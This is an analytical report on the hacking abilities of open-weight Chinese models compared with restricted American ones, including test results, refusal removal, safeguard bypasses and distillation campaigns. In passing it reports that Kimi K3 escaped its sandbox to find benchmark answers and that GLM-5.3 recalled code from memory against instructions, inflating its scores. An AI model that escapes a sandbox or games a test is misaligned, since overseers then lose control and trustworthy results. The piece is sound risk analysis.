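
AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. One run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so at equal cost the lag would be shorter wherever repeated attempts help. They probably help less on a range, because all 70 runs may stall at the same step before taking over the network. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting tokens among many separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, as it does on a range.

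Comparing open-weight models with Opus also makes them look especially cheap, because Opus is expensive. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of about the same ability that also scored 32% on the hacking puzzles. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Low cost alone would give an attacker little reason to prefer an open-weight model to a small closed-weight one, though the lack of monitoring would be a better reason.

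The weights are free to download, but running them privately costs money. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in October, is in the three-trillion-parameter class. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent servers or buy access from a company that runs the model. Private use is therefore out of reach for many casual attackers, but hardly for a state or an established criminal group.

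### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot released its earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, with the weights due by the 27th. A week after the release, the UK and US governments published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model significantly weaker than the latest American ones, though better than GLM-5.2.

The most widely quoted scores from this evaluation are easy to misread because they cover only the writing of exploits. They come from ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported an overall score of 32.2% for K3, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the study did not name. GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's score consists entirely of partial credit for the earlier stages of an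 attack, because it never ran code of its own. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten runs. By then, four closed-weight models on public sale had also taken over the whole network, the best two in 6 and 7 runs out of 10.

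The large gap to the American models is compatible with a lag of 4 to 7 months. The joint evaluation compared K3 with the best models of July, while the lag is the age of the closed-weight models that K3 matches. K3 averaged 17 steps, slightly more than February's Opus 4.6 (16) and well below April's Mythos Preview (22), which suggests a lag of about five months. Judged by the first complete takeover of the network, K3 trailed Mythos Preview by little more than three months, but one success in ten is weak evidence that it had caught up.

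The lag in exploit writing may have been longer. The model never ran its own code, which left it far short of what Anthropic had restricted in April, but the joint evaluation did not convert the ExploitBench scores into months. The Decoder suggested that copying from Claude's answers might explain this weakness, since Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked answers on advanced attacks.

The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, an advantage that an ordinary attacker would not have. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. K3 may therefore already have been more useful to someone who could neither get vetted access to a closed-weight model nor bypass its safeguards, even though K3 trailed in the tests.

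### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after saying it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro still matched Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. It was the first open-weight model to do so.

The new ranges have stronger security than "The Last Ones". Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each:

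| Range | What the model had to overcome | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Antivirus software on every machine and signed network traffic, starting from inside the network | Finished 3 of 10 runs; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10 runs; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines and restricted accounts, starting from outside with one vulnerable website as the way in | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
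| Zero Energy | A secured network with no planted route for an attack | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards turned off, but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that K3.1 Pro refused no tasks and that the testers did not need a jailbreak.

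Ten runs per model are too few to support a stronger claim than "comparable". Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%, and two in ten with a rate between about 6% and 51%. K3.1 Pro could be somewhat better than Mythos 5 at these attacks or noticeably worse. The similar averages on the first range, 20 steps and 19, are better evidence that the two models are close.

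Each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Faisal. An attacker would also pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one takeover would cost about $140 on the first range and $420 on the second. Failed runs may well cost more, since they can continue until the tokens run out. This is still very little for control of a company's network, if the method worked as well on a real one.

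Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro followed about four and a half months later, and its weights came out on 4 November, just under five months after Mythos 5. The count could also start with Mythos Preview on 7 April, because Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved on it only modestly in cyber benchmarks. That would make the gap almost exactly seven months. Both figures fall within AISI's July estimate, and the weights arrived towards the end of the August to November period it implied. At least for attacks on networks, an open-weight developer had matched the spring's large advance about as quickly as earlier, smaller advances had been matched.

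The December tests did not cover exploit writing, the skill that most worried Anthropic in April, so they don't show whether K3.1 Pro had caught up in it. K3 had been furthest behind in that skill in July. An attacker can use known flaws and stolen passwords to do a lot of damage on a poorly maintained network, but needs new exploits to attack well-maintained software. The restriction of Mythos Preview may have delayed attacks that need new exploits by more than seven months.

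Closed-weight models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had taken over the hardest range in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's June model, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It also notes that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

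AISI had published other tests of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September. An open-weight model could take over a network like Zero Energy between late January and late April 2027, 4 to 7 months after that date. Faisal reports that AISI expects today's best closed-weight abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. AISI's July warning still applies, because open-weight developers matching one large advance on schedule is weak evidence that they will match the next.

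## What followed the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

By the end of August, another Chinese open-weight model had almost matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, a skill the December tests left out. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a test in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On that evidence, a model with nearly the exploit-writing ability that Anthropic restricted in April was free to download less than five months later, a shorter lag than the Kimi models' record suggests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer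 lag because it uses Epoch AI's combined scale, which also covers other hacking skills.

### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, as Baptista and Chen reported in August. It presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. These were largely the groups that Project Glasswing had served worst.

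The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's own servers, so they don't protect copies run elsewhere. Those copies keep only the refusal training, which is built into the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in the result. But the testing firm Irregular also found little resistance. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

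Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's scores. It had planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. Remembering the original code helps a model spot a planted flaw, which is where the two versions differ, but it helps much less with a real flaw, which is already in the original. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it to.

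Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves the underlying skill in place. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared the internal states of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, a single direction in those states largely controlled whether the model refused. Editing the weights to erase that direction stopped most refusals and did little damage to other abilities. The edit requires access to the weights but no retraining. Further training on examples of compliance also works.

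An attacker doesn't have to make one of these edited models, which engineers call "abliterated". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert's podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) links to one company that sells access to abliterated models and another that offers an abliterated DeepSeek model. A casual attacker who can't run a large model can rent one, although the company renting it out could record what customers ask.

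An attacker might not even need that with Z.ai's models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and dangerous biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

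Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Mozilla adds security fixes to the public source code of its Firefox browser before it releases the version containing them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention. Anyone who recognises one as a security fix learns of a flaw that is still in users' browsers.

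In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and gave it up to 48 hours. In *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the model had no further help and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them. The aim was to create a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

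GLM-5.3 achieved this against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing cost was about $1,000 per version. A page like this could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. For the most recent versions, the flaws revealed by published fixes were not enough. The model also needed a flaw that nobody had made public, which it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which closed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder.

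The $1,000 covers one more attack after the preparation is done. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A lone amateur would therefore probably pay more than $1,000 for a first success, while a criminal group could spread the cost of preparation over many attacks. Epoch AI spent roughly another $100,000 trying to attack Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

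Neither Z.ai nor the companies running the model for Epoch AI blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could use the same description.

An attacker with a working exploit would still have had to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, the other steps listed in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on flaws that already have a fix. For Firefox, that means luring people to a malicious page, or hacking a site they already visit, before their browsers update. The six Firefox versions were each current for about a week, so someone who started on release day and finished the exploit within two days would have had around five days left to use it. They would then have had to use the stolen logins before the owners or the websites cancelled them.

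Criminals were already carrying out the remaining steps before they had language models, so the need for those steps is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic describes exploit writing as the step that had been most limited by scarce expertise. In its own study, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The tests are too different to rank the two models, but by autumn people could do this kind of work without Anthropic's permission.

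Browsers are also among the easier products to protect, since Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Epoch AI worries more about phones and home routers, whose updates can take weeks or months. It advises developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. This is awkward for open-source projects, because their code is public and some people are clearly watching it. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose security fix drew a scan ten minutes after he proposed it.

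### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to weaken the hacking skill itself. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its model kept getting better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody was trying to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

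Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained without the removal. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

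The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Training added 57 points without the filter and 48 with it. Much of the remaining gain probably came from a general improvement in programming, which is also how Anthropic explained Mythos Preview's abilities. An attacker can make more than three attempts at a flaw, which would probably shrink the difference the filter makes.

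These are Moonshot's own figures, from a benchmark it has not published, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. AISI could test only the filtered version, so its December results don't show how much capability the filter removed.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed-weight models that have been public for at least three months. The public can use those models only with safeguards, however, which makes the comparison less reassuring. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash provides a better argument for the filter. By Moonshot's count, it scored 85.7% on this test, higher than the released Kimi but lower than the unfiltered version. If the numbers are right, the filter kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better exploit writer than they could already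 download.

Moonshot has not said whether further training would restore the missing skill. The best evidence that the effects of removing training data can last comes from biology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without material useful for biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods applied after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

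I would be wrong to expect as much of Moonshot's filter.

 

O'Brien and colleagues' result may not apply to K3.1 Pro, for two reasons. They filtered the training data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and filtered only the later stages. Hacking also depends less on particular facts than weapons biology does, and more on programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Practice material is easy to produce because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The main obstacle to retraining the model is its size.

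### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

By early October, people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month without any visible disaster. Lambert concluded on 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He thought a leak would have led to more cybersecurity incidents, but that these would have sped up an existing trend. He also argued that people who warned about open weights had made a prediction that could now be checked against events.

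*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic was more careful and wrote that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". A quiet month is stronger evidence against Wiblin's statement than against Anthropic's.

Over the following month, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws, including one nicknamed PHP2Shell and another in the code-hosting service GitLab, and people online began talking about "Black October". LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models, reported a security incident on 21 October. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major incident later that month, though Lambert points out that thefts are so common in that industry that one more proves little.

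On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for the expensive change he expected in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse. He still thought that several things had to go right for an attacker before an exploit did any harm, and used Epoch AI's Firefox page as his example.

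The bigger problem with Lambert's original claim, beyond its wording, is that it uses what happened after August to judge what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic's partners had been searching their software with Mythos Preview for almost five months. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. This objection is strongest for products such as browsers and operating systems, whose owners used the time well. It is weaker for volunteer projects, where most reported flaws were still unfixed in the autumn, and Lambert could fairly ask why attackers had not done more with those flaws.

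A month is also a short trial. Criminals need time to build a new model into their work, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happens. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI adds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can. Lambert answers that open models help to balance attack and defence. They have helped a defender at least once, when the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions, but Papadatos thinks this is overstated.

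### Flaws disclosed and flaws exploited

October's wave consisted mostly of disclosures, and a disclosed flaw does no damage until someone uses it. By mid-November, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. In July, the firm had put the share at about 1% for flaws that AI discovered (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

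If the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady while the total has doubled, they are exploiting about twice as many as before. Other counts show a smaller rise. Cisco's research unit Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly rate was therefore about two-thirds higher than in 2025.

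Neither the number of published flaws nor the number listed as exploited is very reliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 flaws published and 674 listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, but its operators refuse to calculate the ratio. More organisations can now assign official ID numbers to flaws, which raises the published count without making anyone less safe. A low exploited share may therefore partly reflect better record-keeping.

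The government's list also omits some flaws that attackers are using. In November VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. It set up decoy systems in seven countries, and attacks began the next day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) counts more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, using eight different flaws. None of the eight was on the government's list by 4 December. The targets were decoys, so no patients lost data in these attacks, but the speed of the attacks shows how little time a clinic would have had to update.

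Microsoft's figures seem to show the widest gap between disclosure and exploitation. Its October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already used. The September release covered 975, of which attackers had used three. Before June, the company had averaged about 100 flaws a month. The exploitation counts only include attacks that came before the fix, so they leave out the patch gap, where Epoch AI's experiment suggests open-weight models may be most useful. Google's researchers also think that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study fixes than to look for unknown flaws.

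None of this evidence isolates the effect of GLM-5.3. Google's figures end in August, just as the weights came out, and VulnCheck's estimate is from July. The autumn totals include attacks by people using closed-weight models or no AI.

### Tracing an attack to a model

Blanco found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert lists October's incidents without linking any to a particular model. The podcast cites security analyst John Hultquist's update that the PHP flaw had not yet caused a disaster. The clearest case of an open-weight model escaping its sandbox happened during a test in August, when Kimi K3 got out and went online to look for the benchmark's answers, according to Constantin.

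The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence against misuse for open-weight models than for closed-weight ones. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what their customers ask and can report attacks they discover. When someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, Z.ai has no record of it. The finished exploit is ordinary code, so investigators can rarely tell from it whether a model was involved, or which one.

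Public exploit code doesn't help much either. VulnCheck had reviewed over 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of its total for all of 2025. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public, and that many of the projects his team rejects contain no exploit code. To find out whether an attacker used GLM-5.3, an investigator would probably need the attacker's computer or the records of a company that rented out the model.

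## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

American companies and officials accuse Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers of staying close behind American ones through distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American models. If the accusation is true, keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it seems, because a rival can train on any answer the developer sells. The accusers have fairly good evidence that the copying took place, but much weaker evidence that it taught Chinese models to hack.

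### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the copier's own model the student. The student can already read and write, because its developer has trained it on a huge amount of general text. Suppose the teacher answers a question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the quantity

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

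where p is the probability that the student gives to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. L is large when the student gives low probabilities to the words the teacher used. After many examples, the student answers more like the teacher, even on questions outside the set.

Today's models write out their reasoning before they answer, and on hard problems that reasoning is often more useful to a copier than the answer, so developers hide it or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that anyone who extracts this reasoning could use it to reproduce the model's capabilities. Copiers try to extract it or get the model to make up a substitute. DeepSeek, for example, asked Anthropic's Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer.

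The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, which takes a large supply of tasks and a way to judge the student's attempts. A computer can check some results automatically, but an essay or a business analysis needs a competent reader, and the teacher can fill that role. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek gave Claude marking criteria and used it to supply the rewards. Copiers can also have the teacher write tens of thousands of new tasks. The student then trains on its own developer's computers, where the teacher's developer can't see or stop it.

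A student model rarely becomes better than its teacher through imitation alone, but it can through reinforcement learning, at least on tasks where a computer can check the result. Writing exploits is one such task, because it is easy to check whether an exploit works.

### Why companies disagree about it

Developers routinely distil their own largest models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Anthropic doesn't object to that, but it says outsiders who copy Claude violate its terms of service, and it doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to distil a model without permission. The copiers typically work through networks of fake accounts, opened with stolen credit cards and login details.

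China's Ministry of Commerce calls distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide, including American ones, use, and accuses Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. Anthropic is open to a similar charge. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 works. That history makes it harder for Anthropic to claim that training on other people's work without permission is always wrong. But it doesn't excuse the use of stolen cards and logins, which would be fraud regardless of what the copier did with the answers.

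### The accusations from February to July

Complaints about distillation became much more specific in 2026. Computer Weekly reported in February that OpenAI had warned American lawmakers about DeepSeek's efforts to "free-ride" on the work of American developers. According to Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

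On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying on a far larger scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought to copy Claude's ability to code, use software tools and plan long tasks. DeepSeek sought its reasoning and grading, along with ways to answer sensitive questions that would be acceptable to Chinese censors.

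Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A developer that sells its newest model to everyone can therefore expect copying to start almost immediately.

Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through internet addresses, the data attached to each request and shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff and compared MiniMax's timing with its product plans. None of the other accusations came with as clear an explanation of the method, but the announcement doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust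 Anthropic's reading of them.

In April a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models, according to ASIS International. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

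According to Chen and Zhang (2026) in the *Global Times* article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Anthropic also argued in the letter that distillation would help China match Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions by publication. Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the paper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime of distillation three months later.

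In July Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

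Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in a late stage of K3's training, which can be short, but probably not for most of K3's development. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot released K3, and a restriction on Fable 5 from 12 June shortened that period further.

### The September disclosures

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They add that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

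The advisory lists which models the firms copied and which skills they wanted, but its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot don't explain how the agencies know. Some details are also hard to reconcile. The advisory dates DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The main accusation may still be true, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

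The next day, the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. In the statement Chen and Li quote, it mostly defended distillation as a normal practice and did not discuss the individual campaigns. This seems more like a defence of what the firms did than a denial that they did it.

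Anthropic's own September report is more detailed. It accuses seven developers and gives counts for five of them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the counts cover different periods, so daily averages make for a fairer comparison:

| Developer | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
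| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is over five times the figure in the June letter. Most of that traffic must have come after the period the letter covers, unless Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed. Either way, public exposure doesn't seem to have discouraged Alibaba much. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to a second group.

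Anthropic gives no totals for the other two developers, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, and Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the customers' conversations.

Anthropic says it attributes these campaigns with high confidence, but it explains its method less fully than it did in February. Much of what it knows probably came from the content of the requests. Alibaba and SenseTime used Claude to help build their training systems, so their engineers were describing that work to Anthropic. Account records are less reliable evidence because different copiers use the same resellers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

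The report is also hard to reconcile with the advisory's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, most of them to Opus models. The customers thought Kimi was answering, and Moonshot kept at least some of the answers for training. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic doesn't have or chose not to publish.

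On 30 September, OpenAI also reported a campaign against its own models. It had noticed a little suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, about 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts designed to extract hidden reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. The operators had got the models to write out the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

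OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any, citing security. This is the hardest of the year's company accusations to assess. The activity peaked after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it can't explain much of that model's ability, but Moonshot could still have used the data for K3.1 Pro, which came out in October.

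### Whether distillation spreads hacking skill

Exploit writing was not among the skills that Anthropic listed in February, and the copiers had no direct access to the model that was best at it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. A distillation campaign needs thousands of disposable accounts, which would be hard to hide in a programme with about 200 vetted participants. Restricting access seems to have worked against distillation in particular.

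Z.ai came closest to copying hacking skill directly. According to Anthropic, which calls the company by its Chinese name, Zhipu, Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles before it released GLM-5.3. It then collected solutions from the best model of another American developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Z.ai had tried Fable first but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered too much. Its employees chose the other two models expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

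This account makes Anthropic's newest safeguards look good and a competitor's look bad, but it is more believable because it also reports that one of Anthropic's older models was an easy target. Copiers can choose the least protected of several strong models, so a developer's safeguards on its newest models do limited good if its older models or a competitor's have weaker ones.

The campaign probably helped GLM-5.3, but imitation alone is unlikely to explain how well the model writes exploits. Opus 4.6 could rarely turn Firefox flaws into working exploits, while GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on a different exploit-writing test. The unnamed American model's answers may have been better training material. It seems at least as likely that Z.ai started with the puzzles and graded solutions, and its model then improved through practice.

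Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distilling a leading model can help a developer reach dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biology even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its report gives no figures, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

The Chinese models provide better evidence that general skill carries over. K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement at exploiting flaws even though Moonshot removed security material from the later stages of its training. Anthropic had likewise traced Mythos Preview's abilities to general skills such as coding and reasoning, which the distillation campaigns were copying.

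Kimi K3's results suggest that the effect has limits, since it was further behind in writing exploits than in attacking a simulated company network. Much of the work in attacking a weakly defended network is planning, using tools and keeping track of a long task, and copiers can learn these skills from answers about ordinary programming. Writing an exploit also requires detailed knowledge of how a program uses memory and how to defeat its defences, and safeguards on the public models block many of the answers that would teach this. General distillation therefore probably teaches network attacks sooner than exploit writing, although a developer can close the gap with its own practice tasks.

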